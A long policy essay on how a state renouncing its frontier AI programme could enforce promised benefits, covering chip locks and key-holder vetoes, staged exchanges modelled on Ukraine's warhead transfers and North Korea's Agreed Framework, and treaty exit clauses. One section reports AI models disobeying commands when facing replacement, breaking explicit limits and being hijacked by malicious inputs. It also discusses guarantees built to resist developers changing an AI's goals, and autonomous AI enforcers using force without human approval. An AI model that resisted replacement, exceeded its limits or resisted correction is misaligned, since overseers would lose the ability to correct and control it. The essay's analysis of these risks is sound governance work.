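A veto has to work even when the other side wants to ignore it. In 1960, members of the US Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American guard to stop the pilots from leaving with them. The United States had almost no physical control over bombs it legally controlled. In 1962 it began fitting them with electronic locks called permissive action links. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar idea for AI chips, which would carry out instructions only after several parties had signed them cryptographically.

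Suppose the laboratory wants to train a new model. It sends each key holder a description of the run, including its size, purpose and location. The holders check that the run is allowed and that the auditor has certified all payments due. If they approve, they sign the request with their secret keys. The chips verify the signatures and work for 30 days, after which they need new signatures.

Requiring signatures for every small experiment would paralyse the laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a board approve only certain internal uses of finished models and the training of large models at new levels of computing power. It suggests a simple majority for reversible decisions and a larger one for decisions that may be irreversible. Training runs are also a good thing for a state to halt if it has not received its promised benefits, since halting services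 already in use could harm hospitals in other renouncing states.

The effect of a refusal depends on the rule.

| Rule | What one refusal does | How the rule could fail a renouncing state |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | Nothing, unless the refuser holds most of them | The largest owner decides alone |
| Any six of nine keys | Nothing, unless three other holders refuse too | The paying side satisfies six holders and cheats three |
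| All nine keys | Stops the operation | Another holder can stop the laboratory and everyone's income |
| Expiring licence with a fallback | Returns the chips to a basic set of permitted uses | The basic uses may be profitable enough without paying |

Only the third rule gives each state a veto, and it invites extortion. A state owed $6 billion could demand $60 billion, knowing that the laboratory would lose that much in a 37-day stoppage. States would also refuse for unrelated reasons, such as a trade dispute. If each of nine holders had a 2% chance a year of doing so, the laboratory would have a 17% chance of a stoppage each year.

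A narrower veto would be easier to accept. A renouncing state could be allowed to block only a tenth of the laboratory's chips, and only after the auditor certified a missed payment. Losing those chips for a month would cost the laboratory roughly $5 billion, close to the payment it had withheld. Even this veto may be hard to get accepted, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using the chips.

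### If the host seizes the site

Forethought says its plan must prevent an American takeover of the data centres. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give each founder a part. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

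The weak point is that ordinary chips need unencrypted weights to run the model. A host that copied the weights while the model was running would no longer need the other founders' keys and could run the copy on chips outside the arrangement. The other founders could still use the kill switches, but doing so would shut down the machines that produced their own benefits.

Cryptography might one day close this gap. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists several methods, including splitting a model so that no party ever holds all of it, computing on data that stays encrypted, and running the model inside secure hardware. It treats all of them as unsolved for this purpose.

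A government can take over a company that becomes too powerful, but no higher authority can take over a project that governments run, so politics offers less protection than usual. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips, but that a consortium which included the whole chip supply chain would face fewer such threats. Such a consortium would be safer for its members, but a renouncing state outside it would have fewer potential allies.

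### Limits built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, proposes a separate processor on each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done or block work that broke agreed rules. Whoever designed this processor could hide a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that two rival blocs each supply one, and that the chip lock itself if the two disagree. Countries in neither bloc could trust the result as long as the blocs did not collude.

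That condition might fail in a dispute over benefits. If the United States and China jointly controlled the laboratory, both would save money by cheating a third country. The third country would want its own processor on the chip, or at least its own inspectors at the factory.

Inspection works better against large-scale cheating than against model theft. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With only one altered device, the chance would be 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie note that one such device may be enough to extract a powerful model. Each new generation of chips would also need new locks and new inspections.

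None of this is ready, and Patell and Guest report an estimate that the hardware could take several years to develop. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building prototypes of verification tools and a fully verifiable data centre.

### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

Another approach restricts the AI systems instead of the chips. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states use AI agents that follow orders unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. It suggests that such agents could make promises to share AI's benefits "nearly irrevocable".

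AI agents cannot deliver money by refusing to act, so the treaty would have to forbid some other action until the payment is made. For example, the agents that run the laboratory's accounts could refuse to pay its owners until the renouncing state had received its share.

Before acting, an agent would reason about whether its plan broke the treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in this proposal, which assumes that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and then decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss several ways this could fail. Outsiders can hijack agents with malicious inputs, and leading models have disobeyed direct commands in tests when they faced replacement. AI systems became much more capable in 2026, but agents still sometimes broke explicit limits while pursuing their assigned goals.

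*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a way to constrain an agent without having to trust it. The agent must attach a mathematical proof to each action, and a small, simple program allows the action only if the proof is correct. In one example, an agent booking a trip must prove that it will spend no more than 2,000 and that every hotel is rated at least 7. A laboratory's payment agent could similarly be required to prove that 1% of certified revenue had gone to the renouncing state before it paid anyone else.

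A weak state's own engineers could check such a program, which makes it more attractive than a promise about an AI system's character. But the program cannot verify the revenue figure or stop the laboratory from paying its owners from another computer.

### Guarantees that outlast one model

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a later action difficult or impossible. Their examples are AI systems that lack dangerous military abilities or will not use them to attack. The equivalent for sharing benefits would be a laboratory whose AI systems stopped working for any owner that defaulted on its obligations.

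The renouncing state would have to verify that the systems it knew about would refuse and that the laboratory had no other systems. Patell and Guest consider both very difficult to verify, especially if the laboratory keeps its methods secret. The laboratory could also remove a model's safeguards after an inspection.

An AI system that honours the treaty could still help to build a successor that does not. As a possible solution, Patell and Guest suggest that each system should help create a successor only if it carries the same guarantee. They doubt that this is technically achievable and warn that it could be dangerous, because developers may need to change a system's goals to prevent an accident, and a guarantee that survives every new generation works by resisting such changes.

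It is therefore hard to say who should be able to amend the guarantee. If the laboratory's owners can amend it alone, they can cancel the benefits, but if nobody can, a drafting mistake may be permanent. Requiring the renouncing state's consent avoids both outcomes, but the state then relies on a shared key again, with the same risks of extortion and seizure.

### Penalties that need no new decision

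*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares controls on nuclear technology, human-subjects research and exports, and concludes that automatic penalties work better than discretionary ones. Patell and Guest examine an extreme version, automatic degradation, in which evidence of an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets. One example is a switch that cuts power to military data centres.

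They cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. Any participant could report a serious breach by Iran to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

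The procedure protected only one side of the deal. When the United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, it faced no automatic penalty. Iran, which had limited its nuclear programme, could respond only by reducing its own compliance. A state that gives up its frontier AI programme should insist that any automatic penalty also applies to the side providing the benefits.

The trigger should be as simple as possible, a point Patell and Guest make about weapons that work only under certain conditions. A missile can detect fairly reliably whether it has crossed a border, but it could not easily determine who started a war. The sample clause is similarly simple, since it is triggered if money has not reached an account by a set date. Patell and Guest also warn that each side may argue for tests it secretly knows how to fool.

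Even a good trigger will sometimes go off by mistake. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, a 30-year agreement has a 26% chance of at least one. The parties can reverse the penalty and pay compensation if it is a month without a tenth of the chips, but not if it is the destruction of data centres.

### Destroying each other's computers

The AI Futures Project describes its Plan A as intentionally entering "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either country detected a breach by the other, it could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change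 the ending*, the data centres would be in third countries so that they could be attacked without bloodshed or a world war.

Astral Codex Ten calls the deal "trustless", meaning each side should gain even if it expects the other to cheat. Forethought doubts that the threat would work in practice. Plan A pauses software progress while the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. On the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. An improvement that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040, which might leave the other side only hours to notice and respond.

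China might also choose not to carry out its threat if the United States cheated, because it would lose its own data centres, and probably its chip factories and robots too. Both countries would keep some older chips in storage, but the United States would have far more of them. Forethought calculates that China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. A Chinese government in that position might well prefer to join the race.

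*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that either country might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance because its economy depended less on AI chips. Experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had broken the rules, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own, and that vulnerable data centres encourage each side to strike early in a false alarm.

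Plan A's threat is far too large to enforce a dividend, since nobody would wreck two economies over a missed $6 billion payment. The encrypted messages are more useful, because a key holder could withhold them from a small share of the chips. Under Plan A, though, the United States and China hold the keys, so other countries would have to negotiate for some of them.

### Whether to trust an untested enforcer

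Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheating state's data centres without human approval, to make the threat of destruction credible. Whether that would be wise is part of a larger disagreement about AI and treaties.

On a hopeful view, AI could make binding agreements between rival powers possible for the first time. The American states and EU members created higher authorities to enforce their agreements, but rival great powers have never had an enforcer that both would trust with enough force to do so. They might trust an AI system that they had trained together, could inspect at any time and kept in joint custody. Unlike a government's aims, the system's would not be subject to change at an election.

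Forethought imagines the United States and China building an impartial military force run by such AI systems. In the past, the incentive to seize control of an enforcer that strong would have been enormous. Forethought thinks joint design could in principle make an AI enforcer tamper-proof, and it is more hopeful than not that some mix of mechanisms could hold a deal together. But it accepts that leaders may find these mechanisms too strange and untested.

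Leskelä is more cautious in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. Advanced AI systems may be as hard to interpret as brains, and researchers still cannot fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. A much more powerful arbitrator might be able to judge whether other systems were honest, but it could cost more than the agreements were worth. Leskelä thinks early systems might be poor at making credible commitments and later ones better. That would be a problem for a renouncing state, which needs protection early, while its leverage is disappearing. Leskelä also points out that the ability to make binding promises makes threats more effective.

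An imperfect enforcer can still make a deal worth signing. In the earlier example, a state is offered 10 at once and 100 later for a programme worth 50. If an enforcer raised the chance of the later payment from 10% to 60%, the deal would be worth 70 instead of 20, and the state would sign. But if a malfunction would do the state 1,000 worth of harm, a 2% chance of one would cancel the whole gain of 20 from signing. The harm from an armed enforcer with the power to start a war may be far greater than 1,000, and nobody in 2026 could show that the risk of a malfunction was below 2%.

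Most of that danger comes from the weapons. A program that makes payments or suspends a tenth of the chips for a month can do only limited damage, which people can correct. Governments could start by automating those tasks and leave decisions about force to people, though a very powerful paying side might then be able to ignore the penalties.

A reliable enforcer would uphold whatever terms its builders chose, including unfair ones. The United States and China, for example, could agree to divide the gains between themselves. A state that plans to give up its programme therefore needs its share, and its right to block amendments, written into the enforcer's rules before it closes the programme.

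## Exchanging dismantlement for benefits in stages

Governments that cannot agree on an enforcer can still limit their losses by trading in small steps. A state that closes its frontier programme in stages, and receives part of the promised benefits for each stage, can stop as soon as a benefit fails to arrive.

### Why small steps help, and when they stop helping

Suppose a state agrees to give up a programme worth 100 for payments worth 100. If it closes everything at once and the other side breaks its promise, it loses 100. If the two sides divide the exchange into ten steps, the state closes a tenth, collects 10, and only then closes the next tenth. It never has more than 10 at risk. The paying side also risks little, because it pays only for parts that inspectors have seen closed.

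The difficulty comes at the end, when the state has closed the final tenth and the paying side owes 10 but has nothing more to wait for. If self-interested, it then pays only if it would lose at least 10 in some other way by defaulting. A state that expects default keeps its final tenth, and the exchange unravels from the last step back to the first, as cash deals did in Stafford and Trager's model. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) describes a similar temptation for a firm that commits to a level of output in a repeated contest with a rival. The firm gains by breaking its commitment in the final round, so the paper's solution has it pay a deposit to a third party before the contest begins.

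Starting with large steps and making each one smaller than the last can help. Suppose the paying side values each piece at 1.5 times its price, and any default ends the exchange and loses it 2 in reputation. It will then honour a final payment of up to 2. If it defaulted one step earlier, it would lose the 2 in reputation and the gain of 1 it expects from the final piece, so it will honour a payment of up to 3 there. By the same reasoning, each payment can be 1.5 times the one after it. Eight payments that shrink from about 34 to 2 cover almost all of the 100. The state has to risk a third of its programme in the first step, but that is when the paying side has most to lose by cheating.

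Neither design protects a dividend. If the state closes its programme over two years and expects 2 a year for the next thirty, 60 falls due after the last step. Dividing that 60 into smaller instalments doesn't help, because the state has no part of its programme left to withhold if an instalment is not delivered. A deposit in escrow could cover some of those years.

An agreement could also tie a weak state's payments to a stronger state's. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) examines exchanges without a trusted middleman, and counts a protocol as safe if no alliance can wrong an outsider without also wronging one of its own members. An AI laboratory could pay all renouncing states from one account in fixed proportions. If it skipped a payment to a weak state, it would also have to skip one to, say, the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines it needs. The laboratory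 might still compensate the Dutch privately, so the agreement would have to forbid side payments and let auditors look for them.

### Ukraine's warheads for Russian reactor fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and about 2,500 smaller tactical ones in Ukraine. Most of the strategic warheads were on missiles aimed at the United States. Russia had removed the tactical warheads by May 1992, and Ukraine received nothing for them at the time. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011), an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, recounts what followed.

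Ukraine wanted better terms for the strategic warheads: protection after they were gone, compensation for the uranium inside them, help with the cost of destroying missiles and bombers, and a say in how the dismantling was done. A deal with Russia in September 1993 collapsed almost immediately. The United States then joined the talks, and the three presidents signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow.

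Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on "simultaneous actions". Within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium to Ukraine's power stations. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million that it would later have owed Russia for uranium. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling. In private letters, Ukraine promised to send the last warhead by 1 June 1996, and Russia promised to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the tactical warheads Russia already had. Ukrainian and Russian officials soon agreed on monthly schedules for delivering warheads and fuel, and on $400–520 million of debt relief for Ukraine in return for the tactical warheads.

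The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March 1994. Ukraine complained that Russia was slow to respond, but the fuel began to arrive in April. Ukraine was due half a ton of fuel for each warhead, so it had risked about 30 tons of fuel and 3% of its strategic warheads to find out whether Russia would deliver. The exchange then continued through a change of president in Ukraine and repeated quarrels over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet.

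In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief nearly stopped the final warhead transfers. The two governments resolved it, and the last two trains left on 31 May. If the dispute had arisen in July, Ukraine would have had no warheads left to hold back.

Ukraine was still waiting for some of its fuel when the last train carrying warheads left. A White House fact sheet of 1 June 1996, reproduced with the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), describes the fuel rods as still "being delivered". But Ukraine had other leverage over Russia, whose pipelines to western and central Europe ran mostly through Ukrainian territory. American aid had reached almost $400 million, more than twice the promised minimum, and it helped Ukraine destroy its last missile silo in 2001.

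### What the Budapest Memorandum required

The security promises to Ukraine had no end date. Russia, Britain and the United States made them in the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Subject | What the three powers promised Ukraine | What they did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Borders and force | To respect its borders and not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | To defend it, arm it or punish an attacker |
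| Economic pressure | Not to use economic coercion to subordinate its sovereign rights | To compensate it for losses |
| Nuclear aggression by anyone | To seek immediate action by the UN Security Council | To act themselves if the Council was deadlocked |
| Their own nuclear weapons | Not to use them against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power | To remove them from its neighbourhood |
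| Disagreements | To consult | To accept a judge's ruling or a penalty |

Ukraine had asked for more in July 1993, when it proposed a treaty of security guarantees, which American officials resisted. In English, a "guarantee" is stronger than an "assurance", but Ukrainian and Russian have one word for both. The Americans therefore stated for the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance" in the January agreement, and the other two delegations confirmed this. Even so, the National Security Archive holds a record of the presidents' meeting that includes a promise of "full guarantees of security".

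The assurances were also easy for the United States to give. Pifer acknowledges that they repackaged commitments it would have owed Ukraine anyway, as a fellow member of a European security conference and as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine valued having them in a document of its own, signed by Russia, at a time when many Russian politicians still questioned Ukraine's independence.

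Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and stirred up fighting in eastern Ukraine, then invaded the whole country in February 2022. Both attacks grossly violated the memorandum, as Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) discuss in *The Disintegration of the USSR*. In March 2014 President Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state and that Russia had signed nothing with it. This was a weak excuse, because the commitment was to Ukraine, whoever governed it. Ukraine called for the promised consultations, but Russia refused to take part. In October 2014 Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations as a treaty, but the signatories had included no penalty for violations and registration did not add one.

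Britain and the United States did not attack Ukraine, and the Budapest Memorandum did not oblige them to fight for it. The weapons they later supplied and the sanctions they imposed on Russia went beyond what it required. Many Ukrainians still feel cheated, which is understandable because their country gave up a nuclear arsenal and received a promise that gave it no remedy if the promise was broken.

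Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, found no widespread worry in Kyiv in 1994 that Russia would start a major war. Unlike the fuel schedule, the security assurances depended on a forecast of Russian policy twenty years later.

### How much control Ukraine had

Whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent is still in dispute. Budjeryn writes that only the Russian president had the equipment and codes to launch the missiles. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, shared a spoken code with the general who commanded them, and the general was supposed to refuse any Russian launch order that came without it. This veto depended entirely on the general's loyalty. Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that a launch needed orders from both presidents, which Budjeryn considers consistent with her account.

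Ukraine had more control over warheads in storage. Budjeryn first wrote that Moscow ran the central depots, but now accepts Pifer's correction that Ukrainian personnel guarded them. Russia had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution. Polina Sinovets, who edited a history of Ukraine's nuclear policy, doubts that all the tactical weapons had electronic locks like those the United States fitted to its bombs in Europe.

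Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and gained full control of the weapons within 12 to 18 months. That may be right, but Ukraine would then have had to maintain them. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many were already old. Budjeryn explains in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* that only Russia had inherited a full nuclear fuel cycle and the factories that made warheads. Ukrainian officials who studied the question privately expected it to cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing.

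Ukraine probably could not have kept a working arsenal for long, but it could bargain because it was able to delay the warheads' removal. A state with a frontier AI programme fully controls that programme and may already earn money from it, so it has more to lose than Ukraine did.

### Oil and reactors for North Korea's freeze

Ukraine's warheads left the country permanently, whereas North Korea agreed in October 1994 to stop using facilities that it would keep for years. Under the *Agreed Framework* with the United States, it would freeze one small working reactor, two larger unfinished ones and a plant that could extract plutonium for bombs. The United States would arrange for North Korea to get two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and would supply heavy fuel oil until the first was ready.

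| Stage | North Korea's step | Benefit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 1994 | Freeze the facilities under inspection | Oil within three months, rising to 500,000 tons a year | The freeze held for eight years, and the oil came but often late |
| Once much of the first new reactor was built | Account for all the plutonium it had ever made | Key nuclear parts | Never reached |
| As the nuclear parts arrived | Send its old fuel rods abroad | Completion of the first reactor | Never reached |
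| After the first reactor was complete | Dismantle the frozen facilities | Completion of the second reactor; the target for both was 2003 | Never reached |

North Korea could therefore keep the old fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, until the new reactor was well advanced. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the agreement postponed both dismantling and the inspection of suspected waste sites for at least five years.

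The American commitment rested heavily on one president. In a *Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. If the reactor project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would seek to have the United States provide the reactors, subject to Congress's approval. Less than three weeks later, the opposing party won both houses of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* notes that Congress had a critical role in carrying out the accord. Congress kept the oil budget tight and attached conditions, and shipments fell behind.

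Other countries had to pay for most of the reactors. The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to build them, but its members argued for years over who would pay what. They eventually divided the estimated $4.6 billion cost, with South Korea to pay 70% and Japan $1 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. After North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in August 1998, Japan suspended its support for the project for some weeks.

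According to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*, the organisation signed the main construction contract in December 1999, with a base price of $4.182 billion. Workers began digging the foundations in September 2001 and poured the concrete for the reactor buildings in August 2002. The reactors were then still years from completion, though the target date was a few months away.

In October 2002 an American envoy accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a separate route to a bomb. According to Brookings (2006), North Korean officials admitted it, although their government later denied that they had. KEDO stopped oil shipments from December. North Korea expelled the inspectors that month, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted its reactor. KEDO slowed construction, suspended it in December 2003 and formally ended the project on 31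 May 2006. South Korea and Japan wrote off their losses, and KEDO's members kept nuclear components they had never delivered, according to Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

### Who broke the Agreed Framework

KEDO's board blamed the project's collapse on North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the steps that the reactor contract required. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment by name, but NTI notes that it required North Korea to take steps towards implementing an earlier declaration with South Korea, in which both had renounced enrichment plants. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant in 2010. That makes the accusation hard to dismiss, although it is still uncertain how far the enrichment work had got by 2002.

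North Korea blamed the United States. In October 2002 its foreign ministry complained that the country had kept its facilities frozen for eight years, while the builders had barely started on reactors due in 2003. The United States had also agreed to move towards normal relations and to give formal assurances against nuclear attack. Instead, President Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil", and American planners listed it as a possible nuclear target. Brookings also says the Bush administration was moving away from the agreement before the confrontation over enrichment. Charles Kartman, a former head of KEDO, complained in 2006 that governments were isolating and threatening troublesome regimes instead of coaxing them.

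North Korea's breach looks more serious. The 2003 date was a target rather than a deadline, and North Korea probably began enrichment work in the late 1990s, while it was still receiving oil. But slow construction gave it an early reason to doubt that it would ever get the reactors, and a government with that doubt may well want a hidden substitute. An AI laboratory that delivered benefits late could give a renouncing state the same reason to keep a secret programme.

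The stages did limit the damage. KEDO's members lost about $1.5 billion but never handed over the key nuclear parts. North Korea lost eight years of plutonium production, but it kept its reactor and restarted it within about two months. But a nuclear reactor is a poor benefit for a staged deal, because a half-built reactor produces no electricity. North Korea had to maintain its freeze for years while waiting for one large reward. Oil suited the arrangement better, because a missed shipment was obvious within weeks and was only a small part of the total.

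### A schedule for closing an AI programme

The schedule below is an invented example for the renouncing state in the earlier sample clause. The laboratory pays the state $20 billion while the programme closes, then a dividend of at least $2 billion a year for thirty years. Each benefit is due within a week after inspectors confirm the corresponding step.

| When | What the state does | Benefit due | Can the state reverse its step? | Can the paying side withdraw the benefit? |
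|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Halts its large training runs | $2 billion, and remote access to the laboratory's models | Yes, within days | The access, but not the cash |
| Months 4, 7, 10 and 13 | Moves a quarter of its AI chips each time to inspected sites in a neutral country | $3 billion for each quarter | Only if the host country returns them | No |
| Month 16 | Disbands its research teams, and the laboratory hires those who want to move | $2 billion, and the recipes for ten new medicines | Partly, if enough people return | No |
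| Month 20 | Converts half its sites to other uses | $2 billion | Yes, but it takes a year or more | No |
| Month 24 | Converts the remaining sites | $2 billion | Yes, but it takes a year or more | No |
| Years 3 to 32 | Keeps the programme closed | At least $2 billion a year | Only by rebuilding the programme | Yes, by not paying |

The halt comes first because it is easy to undo. If the first $2 billion doesn't arrive, the state resumes training the following week and has lost very little. The paying side might object to spending $2 billion on a halt that could end at any moment, but North Korea's freeze was worth having for the eight years it lasted.

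Moving the chips is much harder to reverse, so in return the state should receive something equally hard to take back, such as cash in its own account rather than remote access.

Equal payments for the chips could still be a mistake. A state that has sent away three-quarters of them may be unable to train a frontier model, in which case keeping the last quarter would give it little leverage. Instead of four payments of $3 billion, the state could ask for the same total in payments of $5 billion, $4 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion. It would then receive more of the money while it can still threaten to stop, and the paying side would have less to gain by withholding the later payments.

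The transfer of staff is the least certain step. A democratic government cannot order researchers to emigrate, and nobody can make them forget what they know. Inspectors also cannot prove that a state has deleted every copy of its models. The side providing the benefits should therefore expect the state to keep some ability to restart its programme. The state should also take into account that every researcher who moves makes the laboratory stronger.

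Some governments will think two years is too long to leave a dangerous programme partly intact. Negotiators could shorten the schedule to four months, to match Scher and colleagues' deadline for gathering chips. But the steps would then be about two weeks apart, and a bank delay or a disputed chip count could hold up the whole exchange.

Reordering the steps cannot protect the dividends in the last row of the schedule, because they fall due after the final site has closed. Even at the minimum rate, they make up $60 billion of the promised $80 billion. The state might try to keep a tenth of its chips to bargain with later. But if chips lose 40% of their usefulness each year, that reserve would have less than a tenth of its original usefulness after five years. Ukraine's warheads were ageing in much the same way. To have anything worth trading in 2040, the state would need permission to keep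 replacing its chips.

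## Writing exit rights and keeping the capacity to restart

If the payments stopped in 2040, a state with working chips would need a lawful way to use them. An exit right would let it legally leave the agreement or suspend its duties under stated conditions. But the right would not give chips to a state that had none, or make up for the years of research it had missed.

### Legal ways out

Most treaties specify how a party may leave. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) counts at least thirteen articles of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* that can supply rules when a treaty does not. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

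The simplest way to secure an exit right is to include a withdrawal clause. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if every party consents. If the treaty has no exit clause, under Article 56 a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a state normally has to leave the whole treaty, so without special wording a renouncing state could not reopen its programme and keep its claim to future dividends.

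A state can also respond to a material breach, which Article 60 defines as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the victim may then suspend or end it. If there are more parties, the victim has fewer options. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty only between itself and the defaulter. Any other party can suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position.

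These rules work poorly for a missed dividend. If State B withheld $800 million, it would argue that the agreement exists to prevent a catastrophe and that the money is incidental. Even if the renouncing state won that argument, it could suspend its duties only towards State B, and a state cannot restart a frontier programme towards one country alone. One missed payment also hardly changes the position of every party. Articles 57 and 60 let negotiators write their own rules, so the agreement should define a certified shortfall as a material breach and list the duties that the unpaid state may suspend, much as the Montreal Protocol ties developing countries' duties to funding.

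Changed circumstances are the least promising ground for leaving. Under Article 62, the change must be one the parties did not foresee, remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. A renouncing state could hardly call the laboratory's growth unforeseen, since that growth was the reason for the deal. Hungary tried this argument in 1992 to escape a treaty on Danube dams, citing the end of communism and new environmental knowledge, and the International Court of Justice rejected it. The strict test also protects the renouncing state, because the side providing the benefits could not use its own new wealth or power as an excuse to leave.

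Article 65 requires a state to give reasons before leaving or suspending a treaty and, except in special urgency, to wait at least three months for objections. Under Article 45, a state that knows about a breach but acts as if it accepts it can lose the right to rely on that breach. A government that tolerates late payments to keep relations friendly should therefore protest each one in writing.

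### Finke's survey of exit clauses

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental agreements. Most of the terms deal with a single state that wants to leave early. None of the agreements specifies conditions under which the whole agreement ends because it has achieved its purpose.

| Agreement | Notice a state must give | Who has used the exit |
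|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, ending no earlier than December 1936 | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
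| START, 1991 | Six months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months | Nobody |

Finke lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three. Like most of the arms treaties in the table, the treaty lets a state leave only if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

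Finke recommends a similar clause for an AI agreement, with four months' notice. He bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the signatories' largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, and the fastest completed frontier facility took about four, so four months' notice should free the signatories from their limits before the outsider overtakes them. This notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). If no capable outsider existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because the Washington treaty did relatively well without an early exit and states have made controversial use of exits from other treaties.

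Finke's proposal limits computing power and includes no dividend, so its notice period protects signatories from outsiders rather than from each other. A renouncing state worried about default would want different terms for each side. It should be able to start rebuilding on the day it gives notice. Scher and colleagues' draft instead requires a departing state to remove or disable its chip clusters during the notice period.

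The paying side should have to give much longer notice. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that exit clauses attract members by insuring them against a bad bargain, while long notice periods discourage sudden, opportunistic exits. The Paris Agreement gives this theory mixed support. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's terms delayed the exit until November 2020, and the country rejoined under his successor 107 days later. Yet the United States had stopped paying the Green Climate Fund in 2017, while still a party. Long notice can keep a payer in a treaty without making it pay, so the duty to pay also needs to survive departure, as in the earlier sample clause. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves.

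### North Korea's one remaining day

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. International inspectors later found that it had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, and they asked to visit two suspected waste sites. On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, after the United States agreed to talks. The talks led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, which promised North Korea oil and two reactors.

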